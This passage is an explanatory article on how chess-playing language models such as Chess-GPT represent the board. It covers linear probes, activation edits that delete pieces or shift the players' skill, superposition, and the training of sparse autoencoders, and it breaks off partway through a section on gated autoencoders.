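# Sparse autoencoder features for board state in chess-playing language models

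## What is a chess-playing language model, and why look for a board inside it?

A chess-playing language model is a neural network that has learned to continue written records of chess games. Like the networks behind chatbots, it is a transformer, but researchers train it from random starting weights only on lists of moves. Chess engines such as Stockfish search through possible continuations using a board and rules that their programmers supply. A language model receives neither, yet it almost always produces legal moves, even late in games that are not in its training data. One explanation is that the network computes the position from the moves and stores it in its internal numbers, where a researcher might find it.

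### How a game becomes text

Chess notation names each of the 64 squares by a letter for its column (a to h) and a digit for its row (1 to 8, counting from White's side). Most game collections use Portable Game Notation (PGN), in which a game might begin "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". White moves a pawn to e4, Black moves a pawn to e5, and White moves a knight (N) to f3. Universal Chess Interface (UCI) notation gives the square a piece leaves and then the square it reaches, so the same three moves become "e2e4 e7e5 g1f3". Both texts lead to the same position, with a white pawn on e4 instead of e2, a black pawn on e5 instead of e7, a white knight on f3 instead of g1, every other piece on its starting square, and Black to move.

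A language model reads text as a series of units called tokens, and the two chess models that matter most here divide games into tokens differently. Chess-GPT, from *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024), reads PGN one character at a time, with a vocabulary of 32 characters, so "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3" is thirteen tokens, including spaces. The UCI chess GPT, from *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar, 2026), has one token for each square, so the same opening is six tokens: e2, e4, e7, e5, g1, f3. Its vocabulary of 72 also includes four letters for the piece a pawn becomes when it reaches the far side of the board. For example, "b7b8q b1c3", in which a pawn becomes a queen and then a knight moves, is split into b7, b8, q, b1, c3.

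"Nf3" leaves out the knight's starting square, so to update a board you have to know where White's knights stand and which of them can reach f3. "g1f3" gives both squares, but you have to know which piece is on g1. The UCI model's tokens follow a scheme from *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021), by Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues, who preferred UCI because the starting square singles out one piece. In their example, after three moves for each side, a PGN prompt ending in "B" could mean White's bishop on c1 or the one on f1, while the UCI token "f1" can only mean the second.

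### Layers, activations and the residual stream

At every point in a game, the network assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that came next, by lowering the sum over the game of −log p(next token | all tokens so far). This loss has no term for legality or winning. Legal moves gain probability only because the training games consist of them.

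The computation starts by replacing each token with a list of numbers, 512 of them in Chess-GPT and 768 in the UCI chess GPT. The length of this list is the model's width. The list then passes through a stack of layers, each with two parts. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens in the same game, and a small network, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, then transforms the list at each token separately. Both parts add their output to the list rather than replacing it. In a simplified form of the notation of Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, with x as the list entering a layer:

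x_mid = x + (sum of the outputs of the attention heads)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

This running total is the residual stream, and its value at one token after one layer is an activation. After the last layer, a matrix converts the total into a score for each possible next token, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. An activation depends only on the current token and earlier ones, so if it encodes the board position, the network has computed that position from the moves so far.

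Because of this additive design, any weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream splits exactly into the contributions of the individual heads and layers, as Nanda and colleagues point out. If a property can be read off with a weighted sum, a researcher can therefore trace its origin.

### Properties as directions

The linear representation hypothesis is that neural networks represent properties of their input as directions in activation space. An activation of 512 numbers is a point in a 512-dimensional space, and a direction is a list of 512 weights. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products gives a number that measures how far the activation points in that direction. If "there is a knight on f3" has a direction in Chess-GPT, this number should be high in positions with a knight on f3 and low in the rest. Subtracting the direction from an activation should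 then act something like taking the knight off the board.

In the standard example, which holds in some language models, adding a fixed offset to the list of numbers for "king" gives a list close to the one for "queen", and the same offset leads from "man" to "woman". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) warns against making too much of this example. One well-known set of word vectors scored 75% on analogy tests of this sort but below 30% on a larger benchmark.

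They also separate a strong version of the hypothesis, on which all the features a network uses are directions, from a weak one, on which some are. Several studies contradict the strong version by finding that language models place the days of the week around a circle, which no single direction can capture. Hardly any result could refute the weak version. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity is definite only if it specifies the model, the place in the network, the feature and the data. These are easy to specify in chess. For example, an experiment can settle whether Chess-GPT represents a knight on f3 as a direction after layer 6, over human games.

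The word "represent" is also ambiguous. Davis and colleagues, following earlier work on language models, distinguish three meanings: the concept occupies its own one-dimensional subspace, a linear classifier can measure it, or adding a vector can change it without changing other properties. A network might carry information that its later layers ignore, so a classifier could measure that information even though changing it would not affect the output.

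### Memorised patterns or a tracked game

This line of research began with a question about what language models in general learn from text. Some critics hold that they store a vast collection of surface statistics, which are correlations between words that do not reflect the process that produced the text. Others suspect that training on text can lead a network to build a world model, an internal representation of the situation the text describes. In chess, a surface statistic might be "a move from f1 in the first few turns often ends on b5". Enough of these might let a network play the opening, where games repeat one another, but it is harder to see how it could use them in a crowded position on move 30 that has never occurred before.

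Toshniwal and colleagues gave a trained model the beginning of a game and the starting square of the next move, then checked whether the square it predicted next was a legal destination. In their example, the bishop on f1 can legally move to five squares, and a prediction of g1 would suggest that the model had lost track of which piece stood on f1. The top prediction was legal 74.0% of the time for a model trained on 15,000 games and 97.7% of the time for one trained on 200,000. Because the test did not examine the model's activations, it could not establish what form any internal board took.

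Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) looked for a board inside a model trained on a simpler game, Othello, in *Emergent World Representations*. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board, and each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The model, Othello-GPT, learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, with one token for each of the 60 squares that a player can fill. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, against 93.29% before training. To test whether the model was memorising games, they trained another copy without any game that opened on C5, one of the four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the error rate on the usual test games rose only to 0.02%.

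They then trained probes, classifiers that learn from labelled examples to predict from an activation whether each square is black, white or empty. The error rate of linear probes never fell below 20%, not much better than on an untrained network. Non-linear probes, which are small neural networks, got the error down to 1.7%. This suggested that Othello-GPT had a board but did not store it as directions. An accurate probe does not show that the network uses the board to predict moves, so Li and colleagues also altered activations until the probe's prediction for a disc changed. The network's predicted moves shifted to match the altered board.

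Nanda and colleagues showed that the linear probes had failed because of the labels they were trained on. The network plays both sides in turn, and it represents each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" relative to the player about to move. Linear probes on the same network reached at most 75% accuracy when the labels were black, white and empty, but 99.6% when they were mine, yours and empty, slightly above the non-linear probe's accuracy on the colours.

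Let c be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let s be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The "mine or yours" label is then the product s × c. If the network stores s × c along one direction and s along another, recovering the colour c requires multiplying the two stored values. A non-linear probe can do this but a linear probe can't, because it only computes a weighted sum, and this explains the gap between them. Karvonen writes in *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* that Nanda suspected the original probes were doing this multiplication. Karvonen also guesses that a network would use this coding because one procedure for choosing a move from a position can then serve both players. The failure of a linear probe may therefore only mean that the researcher chose the wrong labels.

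### Two chess models

Othello-GPT's internal board was clearest in a model trained on random games. A companion model trained on about 112,000 games between human players did noticeably worse, with 5.17% of its top predictions illegal. Human writing is not a random sample of permissible sequences, so if internal boards needed random data, we could learn little from the finding about ordinary language models. Karvonen suspected that there had been too few human games and turned to chess, for which the free playing site Lichess publishes enormous numbers of games. The UCI chess GPT also uses Lichess data.

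| Model | Layers | Width | Training data | One token is | Legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello-GPT | 8 | 512 | 20 million random Othello games | a square | 99.99% |
| Chess-GPT, smaller | 8 | 512 | 16 million Lichess games | a character | 99.6% |
| Chess-GPT, larger | 16 | 512 | the same 16 million games | a character | 99.8% |
| UCI chess GPT | 12 | 768 | 94 million Lichess games | a square or a promotion letter | 99.9% |

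The two versions of Chess-GPT have 25 million and 50 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), far fewer than a typical commercial language model. Both play passable chess. Against the weakest setting of Stockfish, which plays roughly as well as a person rated 1300, the smaller model scored 46% and the larger 64%, counting a draw as half a win.

Small differences in legal-move rate add up over a game. If illegal moves occurred independently, a model with a rate of 99.6% would play 40 moves of its own without an illegal one about 85% of the time, and a model with a rate of 99.9% would do so about 96% of the time. In the UCI chess GPT, however, errors are not independent. Davis and colleagues found that most of them come immediately after a pawn promotion, which occurs in only a third of games and accounts for about one token in a thousand. These errors seem to come more from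 limited experience with a rare token than from a general tendency to lose track of the pieces.

Karvonen also checked whether Chess-GPT was replaying games from its training set. In a random sample of 100 of its games, every one had diverged from all the training games by the tenth turn (20 individual moves), so replay cannot explain its legal moves from that point on. Chess-GPT could still be relying on a subtler kind of memorisation, combining many partial patterns that recur across games, and legal moves alone cannot rule that out.

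The lesson about labels from Othello also applied to chess. Karvonen trained one set of linear probes on positions with White to move and another on positions with Black to move, and the probes recovered the contents of nearly every square. Davis and colleagues kept the labels white and black because, they argued, the two sides play chess very differently, but they trained separate probes for each stage of a move (White's starting square, White's ending square and so on). Every stage except promotion, which mixes the two colours, covers only one side's turns, so switching from white and black to "mine" and "yours" would only rename the labels.

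### Why chess makes a good test

An ordinary chess program can replay any list of moves and report what stands on every square, so researchers have the correct answer for every token of every game without relying on human judgement. Ordinary text has no equivalent, because nobody can write out the full situation behind a paragraph. Davis and colleagues stress that a known board lets them check whether an edit to the network's internal state is correct, whereas in language they could often say only that it was plausible. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) places board games between natural language and artificial data in which the experimenter has planted every feature. Chess is also richer than Othello, because a square has thirteen possible contents (six kinds of piece in two colours, or nothing) rather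 than three, and the data contain human strategy.

A known board makes it possible to grade anything that claims to detect a fact about the position. Suppose a detector should fire whenever there is a white knight on f3, and that this holds in 20 out of 100 positions. The detector fires 10 times and is right in 8 of them. Its precision, the share of its alarms that are right, is 8/10 or 0.8. Its recall, the share of true cases that it catches, is 8/20 or 0.4. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two:

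F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.8 × 0.4 / 1.2 ≈ 0.53

The harmonic mean lies nearer the lower of the two values, so a detector scores well only if both are high. Accuracy would make this detector look better than it is, because it gives the right answer in 86 positions out of 100 (it correctly fires in 8 and correctly doesn't fire in 78). A detector that never fired would still be 80% accurate, but its F1 would be zero. At most 32 of the 768 possible facts of the form "this kind of piece stands on this square" can be true at once, so a detector that never fired would look accurate for most of them. Karvonen and colleagues use F1 to score their detectors.

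## What do linear probes find, and does the model use it?

### One classifier per square

To look for a board inside Chess-GPT, Karvonen trained a separate linear probe for each square at each layer. A probe multiplies the 512 numbers of an activation A by a 512 × 13 matrix of weights W. The matrix has one column for each of a square's thirteen possible contents, with every piece labelled as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. The result is thirteen scores, which a softmax turns into probabilities:

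P = softmax(A · W)

Suppose that for the square f3 the score for "my knight" is 4, the score for "empty" is 1 and the other eleven scores are −2. The softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. "My knight" gets a probability of about 93%, "empty" gets about 5%, and the other eleven options share the rest. The probe predicts the option with the highest probability.

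Karvonen trained the probes on 10,000 games that were not in Chess-GPT's training data and tested them on another 10,000. This training changes only the probes' weights, not Chess-GPT's. Because the labels are relative to the player about to move, each layer needs 64 probes for White's turns and 64 for Black's, or 2,048 across the model's 16 layers. The choice of token also matters, because the board state is ambiguous partway through a move, for example at the "f" in "Nf3". In later work, Karvonen and colleagues read the board at each full stop, which comes just before White's move.

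A more powerful classifier might predict the board better, but a large enough neural network could learn to track the pieces from any record of the moves, so it would be hard to tell whether Chess-GPT or the classifier had computed the position. A linear probe can't track the pieces this way because the board is not a weighted sum of the moves. For example, "Nf3" empties g1 in one game and d2 in another, depending on where the knight stood, but a weighted sum would give "Nf3" the same effect in both. If a linear probe succeeds, Chess-GPT must have done most of the computation.

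### How accurate the probes are

The best probes identified the contents of 99.6% of squares in the 16-layer model and 99.1% in the 8-layer model. Accuracy peaked at layer 6 of the smaller model but not until layer 12 of the larger one, even though Karvonen had thought it would be most efficient for a network to work out the board as early as possible and use the remaining layers to choose a move.

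Karvonen also trained the same kind of probe on copies of both models with random weights. These probes still got about 75% of squares right. A probe can learn a lot from its training labels alone, because at least half of the squares are always empty and many pieces stay on their starting squares for a long time. The random models' activations also retain information about recent moves, though in scrambled form. The difference between the random and trained models is clearer in the F1 scores. Probes on the random models scored 0.82 for empty squares but only between 0.47 and 0.68 for each kind of piece, compared with at least 0.97 for every kind of piece on the trained models.

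Garg (2026) argues in *How High Is 0.6?* that a probe's score can't be interpreted without knowing what score is achievable from simple inputs alone. Garg calls that score the floor, and the distance from it to the best possible score the headroom. For Othello, Garg built a classifier that used only which player had placed each disc and ignored later changes of colour. It got 80% of squares right. The linear probe for black, white and empty got 74%, which is below the floor and so is no evidence of an internal board. The probe for mine, yours and empty got 99% against a floor of 81%, which covers 92% of the headroom by Garg's calculation.

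Compared with probes on random copies of Chess-GPT, probes on the trained models close about 98% of the gap to perfect accuracy for the 16-layer model ((99.6 − 74.7) / (100 − 74.7) ≈ 0.98) and 96% for the 8-layer model. A classifier that sees a summary of the moves, such as the last piece to land on each square, would be a stricter baseline. It would probably score above 75%, but Garg's examples do not include chess, so we don't know how far above. Such a classifier would still often miss that a piece had left a square, because PGN usually gives only the destination.

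Empty squares can also inflate a probe's accuracy. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 chess models on UCI moves, some of them on the Lichess games that Karvonen had collected. For the Lichess model with ordinary next-token training, their probe classified 97.0% of all squares correctly, but only 91.8% of the squares that held a piece or that the probe predicted held one. Across their models, the probes got worse at locating pieces as games went on, but overall accuracy stayed high because more squares became empty. This problem seems to be small in Chess-GPT. When Karvonen and colleagues excluded blank squares and the initial board state from the scoring, their linear probe's F1 fell only from 0.99 to 0.98.

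The two groups also disagree about labels. Karvonen and colleagues say that linear probes on chess models fail if the labels are white and black, but Balogh and Jelasity used those labels. Balogh and Jelasity's models differ from Chess-GPT in notation and width, and they probed the last layer instead of a middle one, so it is unclear what explains the disagreement. The choice of labels therefore matters less for at least some chess models than it did for Othello-GPT.

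Linear probes can find chess positions in general-purpose language models as well as in models trained only on chess. *A geometric relation of the error introduced by sampling* (2026) reports such probes for off-the-shelf Qwen and Mistral models tuned to follow instructions.

### From squares to whole boards

Karvonen first published these results on the online forum LessWrong, reporting an accuracy of 99.2% per square. A commenter objected that "99.2% square accuracy is consistent with 50% position accuracy" and asked whether Karvonen had checked whole positions. The thread shows no reply, and the later paper also gives accuracy only by square and by type of piece.

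If errors on different squares were independent, the probe would get all 64 squares right on about 0.996^64 ≈ 0.77 of boards for the 16-layer model and 0.991^64 ≈ 0.56 for the 8-layer model. But errors are probably not independent, because a probe that puts a piece on the wrong square may also miss it on the right one, which makes two errors on the same board. For a given accuracy per square, more clustering means more perfect boards, so the share of perfect boards is lowest when no board has more than one error.

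| Accuracy per square | Wrong squares per board, on average | Perfect boards if no board has two errors | Perfect boards if errors are independent | Perfect boards if every wrong board has exactly two errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.1% (8 layers) | 0.58 | 42% | 56% | 71% |
| 99.2% (LessWrong post) | 0.51 | 49% | 60% | 74% |
| 99.6% (16 layers) | 0.26 | 74% | 77% | 87% |

So the commenter's 50% is close to the worst case. Even on the more favourable assumptions, the probes on the 8-layer model get at least one square wrong in more than a quarter of positions, although 99.6% of the model's moves are legal. This may be because a move can be legal even if the model is wrong about a distant square. The probes may also make errors that the model doesn't, since they read its activations only approximately.

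### Why decoding does not prove use

As with Othello-GPT, an accurate probe does not show whether the network uses the board information, a problem that Davis and colleagues call the causal gap. For example, a probe gets three quarters of the squares right from the random copies of Chess-GPT, which cannot play chess.

Balogh and Jelasity found signs of such a gap in their chess models. They trained some models with a second objective, which rewarded making the board readable by a linear probe at the last layer. With the Lichess games, this raised the probe's accuracy from 97.0% to almost 100%, but the share of legal moves stayed at about 99.8%. If the model used this board to choose its moves, a more accurate board should have led to fewer illegal moves.

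Balogh and Jelasity also had an opponent choose moves that made the probe's reading of the board as wrong as possible, and then examined the illegal moves that the model made in reply. If a model makes an illegal move because its board is wrong, the move should be legal on that wrong board. Only 19% of the ordinary Lichess model's illegal moves were legal on the board the probe decoded, and only 2% were for the version with the second objective. They conclude that in most of their models the decoded board has no causal role in predicting the next token.

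### Deleting a pawn from the model's board

A more direct test is to change the board in the activations and see whether the moves change to match. Karvonen did this by adding a vector to the residual stream:

x' = x + αp

Here x is the activation, p is the probe's column for one piece on one square, scaled to length 1, and α sets the size and sign of the change. A negative α deletes the piece. Since p · p = 1, the product x · p changes by exactly α, so the probe's score for the piece must fall when α is negative. The experiment tests whether Chess-GPT also plays differently, which the arithmetic doesn't guarantee.

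In one example, Chess-GPT's most likely move is to push White's pawn from c2 to c3. Karvonen subtracted the "my pawn on c2" direction from the activations, left the text of the game unchanged, and removed the pawn from a real board for comparison. Karvonen then sampled five moves from the edited model's probabilities and checked whether each was legal on the board without the pawn. The experiment covered 5,000 positions, and each time Karvonen deleted the piece that the model was about to move. Deleting a random piece would have been a much weaker test, because most of the model's usual moves would still have been legal.

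| Model | Edited? | Legal on the original board | Legal on the altered board |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers | no | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| 16 layers | yes | 85.4% | 92.0% |
| 8 layers | no | 99.8% | 41.0% |
| 8 layers | yes | 81.8% | 90.4% |

The unedited models did badly on the altered board mainly because they kept moving the missing piece. The edit closed about 87% of the gap between 40.5% and 99.9% for the larger model, and about 84% of the corresponding gap for the smaller one. Davis and colleagues report an 88% success rate for probe edits in the UCI chess GPT, though by a different measure.

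An edit that merely made the model less likely to move the c2 pawn would also score well, because most moves by other pieces are legal whether or not that pawn is there. The results for the original board help to rule this out. After the edit, 14.6% of the larger model's moves were illegal on the original board, but only 8.0% were illegal on the altered one, so at least 6.6% of its moves were legal only because the piece was gone. For the smaller model, the minimum is 8.6%. Karvonen's example is a queen moving from d3 to c2, where the pawn had been. Without the edit, the models almost never made moves that were illegal on the original board. These new moves are hard to explain unless later layers were treating the square as empty.

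It is still unclear how much of the improvement comes from disturbing the activations in any direction. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* shows why this matters in a different chess transformer, which evaluates positions without searching ahead. A linear probe detected absolute pins, in which a piece cannot move because it would expose its own king, and editing the network along the pin direction changed its evaluations. But two control experiments, one using a "placebo" direction for a broader concept, cast doubt on this as evidence about pins specifically. Karvonen does not report a placebo edit, such as subtracting the direction for a piece that isn't on the board, so the moves onto vacated squares are better evidence than the rise to 92.0% alone.

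### Which layers matter, and what else changes

The success rates above come from edits at several layers at once. When Karvonen edited the 8-layer model at a single layer, success on the altered board varied greatly:

| Layer edited | Legal moves on the altered board | Difference from the unedited model (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% | −33.3 |
| 2 | 23.0% | −18.0 |
| 3 | 47.6% | +6.6 |
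| 4 | 73.4% | +32.4 |
| 5 | 85.5% | +44.5 |
| 6 | 77.2% | +36.2 |
| 7 | 56.8% | +15.8 |
| 8 | 42.5% | +1.5 |

The caption to Karvonen's table labels the best layer 4 instead of 5, probably because its numbering starts at zero. At the first two layers, the edited model did worse than the unedited one, which suggests that the edit mostly did damage there. At the last layer, the edit made almost no difference (42.5%, compared with 41.0% without it). No layers remain to process an edit made after the last one.

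This may partly reconcile Karvonen's results with those of Balogh and Jelasity, who read the board only at the last layer. A network could use a board in its middle layers to choose a move and still carry the same board at the last layer, where it is no longer needed. However, this does not explain all of their evidence. If the board is correct at the last layer, it was probably correct earlier too, yet their models sometimes made moves that the board ruled out. So a model may use its board, but not fully. Balogh and Jelasity did not edit the middle layers of their models, so we don't know whether such edits would have worked as well as they did in Chess-GPT.

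The size of the edit matters as much as the layer. If α is too small, the model makes the same illegal moves as before, and if it is too large, it outputs random characters. Karvonen tried a range of sizes for each move, and about 98% of the time at least one of them gave a legal move. This is an upper limit rather than a usable method, because you have to know which moves are legal to pick the right size. Setting the size automatically to bring the probe's score for the piece down to −10 worked 1 to 2% worse than using one fixed size. Davis and Sukthankar (2025) found in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* that the size should shrink exponentially as the game gets longer in their chess transformer.

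According to Karvonen's blog post *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, edits succeeded less often when they also added the direction for "empty" on the vacated square. The edits also had side effects. Deleting the c2 pawn removed it from the probes' output but also made the other white pawns less distinct there.

One possible explanation is that the directions for "my pawn on c2" and "my pawn on b2" overlap, so subtracting one also reduces the score for the other. Some overlap is expected, because twelve kinds of piece on 64 squares would need 768 directions, and a 512-dimensional space has room for only 512 at right angles to one another. A commenter on Karvonen's LessWrong post suggested instead that the model represents formations of pieces as well as single pieces, as earlier work on Othello-GPT had found for three discs in a row. Removing one pawn would then disturb every formation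 it belonged to. Karvonen's experiments do not distinguish between these explanations, and both could be true.

### Player skill

Chess-GPT learned from games between people of very different strengths. Weak and strong players choose different moves, so estimating the players' skill would help the model predict the next one. To look for such an estimate, Karvonen trained a probe using the Elo ratings recorded by Lichess, which measure playing strength from past results. The probe classified White's rating as below 1550 or above 2050, using activations from turns 25 to 35. It was right 90.5% of the time for the 16-layer model, compared with 69.3% for the copy with random weights. Its accuracy was highest at the last layer, unlike that of the board-state probes.

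Karvonen then averaged the activations from 2,000 games by strong players and from 2,000 games by weak players, and took the difference between the two averages. The result is a skill vector, which can be added to the residual stream in the same way as a board edit. Its effect was largest in games that began with 20 random moves. The larger model's win rate against the weakest setting of Stockfish was 69.6% from the normal starting position but only 16.7% after random moves. Adding the skill vector raised the win rate after random moves to 43.2%.

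Karvonen's explanation is that a game with 20 random moves looks like a game between beginners, so the model predicts a beginner's moves. Consistent with this, the skill probe classified 99.4% of such games as low-skill. A commenter asked whether random openings make any game more even, regardless of the players' skill. Karvonen tested this by playing two settings of Stockfish against each other, and the stronger one won 81.2% of games both with and without the 20 random moves. From the normal starting position, adding the skill vector raised Chess-GPT's win rate only from 69.6% to 72.3%, but subtracting it cut the rate to 11.9%. Chess-GPT therefore seems to track the players' skill as well as the board state, and to use it when predicting moves.

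### The limits of labels

Karvonen found a representation of skill because it seemed worth looking for and Lichess supplied the labels. A probe can confirm that a network represents a concept the researcher already has in mind, but it can't reveal one that nobody has thought of. Davis and colleagues call this the discovery problem. The thirteen labels for each square don't cover whether a king may still castle or which pieces are pinned, though a researcher could train another probe for each. But Chess-GPT might also rely on patterns of pieces that no chess player has named, and a probe for those would have no labels to train on.

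Labels can also divide the board state differently from the way the network does, as the black and white labels did in Othello-GPT. Even an accurate probe uses the researcher's thirteen options for each square, whereas the network might store "a knight" and "on f3" separately, or combine a knight on f3 with a pawn on e4. To find out how Chess-GPT divides up a position, a researcher needs a method that works from the activations without labels.

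## How is a sparse autoencoder trained on a chess model?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that learns to rebuild another network's activations from a few reusable parts. Each part, called a feature, is a direction in activation space. Researchers train the SAE on the chess model's activations, without giving it boards, labels or a list of concepts to look for. They hope some of the features will represent facts about the game.

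### Superposition

Chess-GPT's 512 dimensions are too few to give each of the 768 piece-on-square facts (8 × 8 × 12) a direction at right angles to all the others. The rules of chess only reduce the number of facts to 734. No pawn can stand on the first or last row, which removes 32, and each side has exactly one king, so the last of its 64 king facts follows from the other 63. The same 512 dimensions must also represent the most recent characters, the players' skill, the right to castle and anything the network has computed about the next move.

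*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) uses the word "superposition" to describe a network representing more features than it has dimensions. This is possible because the number of directions that are almost at right angles to each other grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. In 512 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√512 ≈ 0.04, on a scale where 0 means they are at right angles and 1 means they are identical.

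These small overlaps cause interference, meaning that a reading along one feature's direction also picks up a little of every other active feature that overlaps with it. Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was inactive 80% of the time, the network kept four, arranged in two opposite pairs. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

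Neighbouring corners of a pentagon are 72° apart. If one feature is active with strength 1, a reading along either neighbour gives cos 72° ≈ 0.31, and a reading along either of the other two gives −0.81. The network can remove both errors by subtracting a small constant, which makes the 0.31 negative, and then applying a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. But if two features that are not neighbours are active together, the reading is 0.62 for the inactive feature between them and only 0.19 for each active one. So superposition works well only if few features are active at the same time.

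Chess meets this condition because at most 32 of the 768 facts, about 4%, are true at once. If each piece had a random direction, the overlaps with the other 31 pieces would typically add up to about √31 × 0.04 ≈ 0.25. The reading would then be about 1 for a piece that is present and about 0 for one that is missing, give or take 0.25 in both cases.

A trained network can do better than random directions because facts about the board are correlated. A knight on f3 rules out any other piece there, and a king on g1 often has a rook beside it on f1 after castling. In the toy networks, features that never occurred together pointed in opposite directions, which let a ReLU filter out the interference. Features that usually occurred together were at right angles if there was room and merged into a single direction if there wasn't. Chess-GPT might store a castled king and rook as one direction for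 the same reason, but Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far their results extend to real networks.

The amount of information that can be recovered from overlapping directions depends on how they are read. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two features stored in a single dimension. A weighted sum leaves at least half of the variation in each feature unexplained, but a decoder with a ReLU can recover both almost perfectly if each is rarely active. This is one reason to use a ReLU in an SAE, whereas a linear probe uses only weighted sums.

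Researchers can train an SAE on Chess-GPT without first settling whether the model uses superposition. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) point out that a faithful, sparse and interpretable breakdown of a network's activations would be useful even if the superposition hypothesis were false.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

A standard SAE has two steps. For an activation x, it computes a list of feature strengths f and then a reconstruction x̂:

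f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

The first line is the encoder. In an SAE with 4,096 features for Chess-GPT, W_e is a table with 4,096 rows of 512 weights. Each row works like a linear probe for one feature. The matching entry of b_e is usually negative and sets a threshold, and the ReLU sets any feature that doesn't reach it to zero.

The second line is the decoder. Each column of W_d is one feature's direction, a list of 512 numbers. The decoder multiplies each direction by the feature's strength and adds up the results. It also adds b_d, a list of 512 numbers that is the same for every reconstruction, so the features only have to represent how an activation differs from b_d.

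Training adjusts the weights to lower this loss, averaged over many activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … )

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second, the sparsity penalty, is the sum of all the feature strengths multiplied by λ, a number the researcher chooses. The sum is the L1 norm of f, because strengths are never negative. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a less accurate reconstruction.

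Without the penalty, an SAE could copy every activation perfectly and reveal nothing about chess. It could do this with only 1,024 features, using one for the positive part and one for the negative part of each of the activation's 512 numbers. About 512 of these features would be active on every input.

The penalty on total feature strength discourages the SAE from copying each number separately. If Chess-GPT marks a knight on f3 by adding a vector of length 1 spread evenly over all 512 numbers, each number changes by 1/√512, so the copying features need a total strength of 512/√512 ≈ 22.6 to rebuild the vector. A single feature pointing in exactly the right direction needs a strength of only 1. An SAE therefore lowers its loss by devoting features to directions that recur across many activations, which is how it can find a knight on f3 without labels for knights.

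The sparsity penalty can also favour a single feature for a combination of pieces. Suppose a king on g1 and a rook on f1 each add a vector of length 1, at right angles to each other. Two separate features would add 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty, while a single feature pointing halfway between them would reconstruct both and add only √2 ≈ 1.41. The single feature doesn't lower the penalty when only one of the pieces is present, so whether merging helps depends on how often they appear together.

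The decoder's columns must have a fixed length of 1. Otherwise, training could halve the penalty by halving every strength and doubling every column, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged.

In each training step, the training program runs some games through the chess model, whose weights are frozen, and collects the activations at one layer. The SAE reconstructs a batch of these activations, and the program computes the loss and adjusts the SAE's weights slightly to reduce it. The program does not use the board state or the chess model's next-token loss.

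### Shrinkage

The penalty has an unwanted side effect, which is easiest to see with one number and one feature. Let x be the true strength and f the strength that the SAE assigns. The loss is

(x − f)² + λf

Its slope with respect to f is −2(x − f) + λ. Setting this to zero gives the lowest point:

f = x − λ/2

If x = 2 and λ = 0.5, the loss is lowest at f = 1.75, where the reconstruction error is 0.0625 and the penalty is 0.875, for a total of 0.9375. Setting f = 2 reconstructs x exactly, but the penalty alone is 1. So even an SAE that could reconstruct x exactly gets a lower loss by underestimating it. This effect is called shrinkage, or feature suppression.

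The sparsity penalty subtracts the same amount from every feature, so weak features lose a larger share of their strength. With λ = 0.5, a true strength of 0.5 shrinks to 0.25, and any true strength below 0.25 becomes zero.

Wright and Sharkey (2024) derived this result in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* and measured shrinkage in Pythia-70m, a small language model trained on ordinary text. At every layer but the last, the reconstructions were on average less than 90% as long as the original activations. They then rescaled the features and retrained the decoder without the penalty, which cut the reconstruction error by about 9%. Contrary to the one-dimensional formula, shrinkage in Pythia-70m depended on how often a feature was active, perhaps because real features interfere with one another.

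Shrinkage seems to be a minor problem in Chess-GPT. Karvonen and colleagues measured it with a number γ, which is 1 for an unbiased SAE and below 1 if the reconstructions are too small. γ was around 0.98 for chess and 0.80 for Othello, a difference they suggest may come from the models or the data.

Shrinkage may also depend on whether the loss squares the reconstruction error. The formula Karvonen and colleagues print for their standard SAE does not. In the one-number example, an unsquared error would cause no shrinkage if λ were below 1, because each unit of missing strength would add 1 to the error and take only λ off the sparsity penalty. In a 512-number activation, shrinkage returns if other parts of the activation are also wrong, and it grows with the size of those errors.

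### Gated SAEs

Rajamanoharan and colleagues observed that the encoder of a standard SAE does two jobs at once. It detects which features are active, and it estimates how strong they are. Detection needs the penalty, since otherwise too many features would be active, but the penalty distorts the estimates. Their gated SAE computes the two separately:

g = W_gate(x − b_d) + b_gate

f = [1 if g > 0, otherwise 0] × ReLU(W_mag(x − b_d) + b_mag)

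The gate g determines whether each feature is on, and the second factor sets its strength. Each row of W_mag is a rescaled copy of the matching row of W_gate, so a gated SAE needs only two extra numbers per feature instead of an encoder twice the size.

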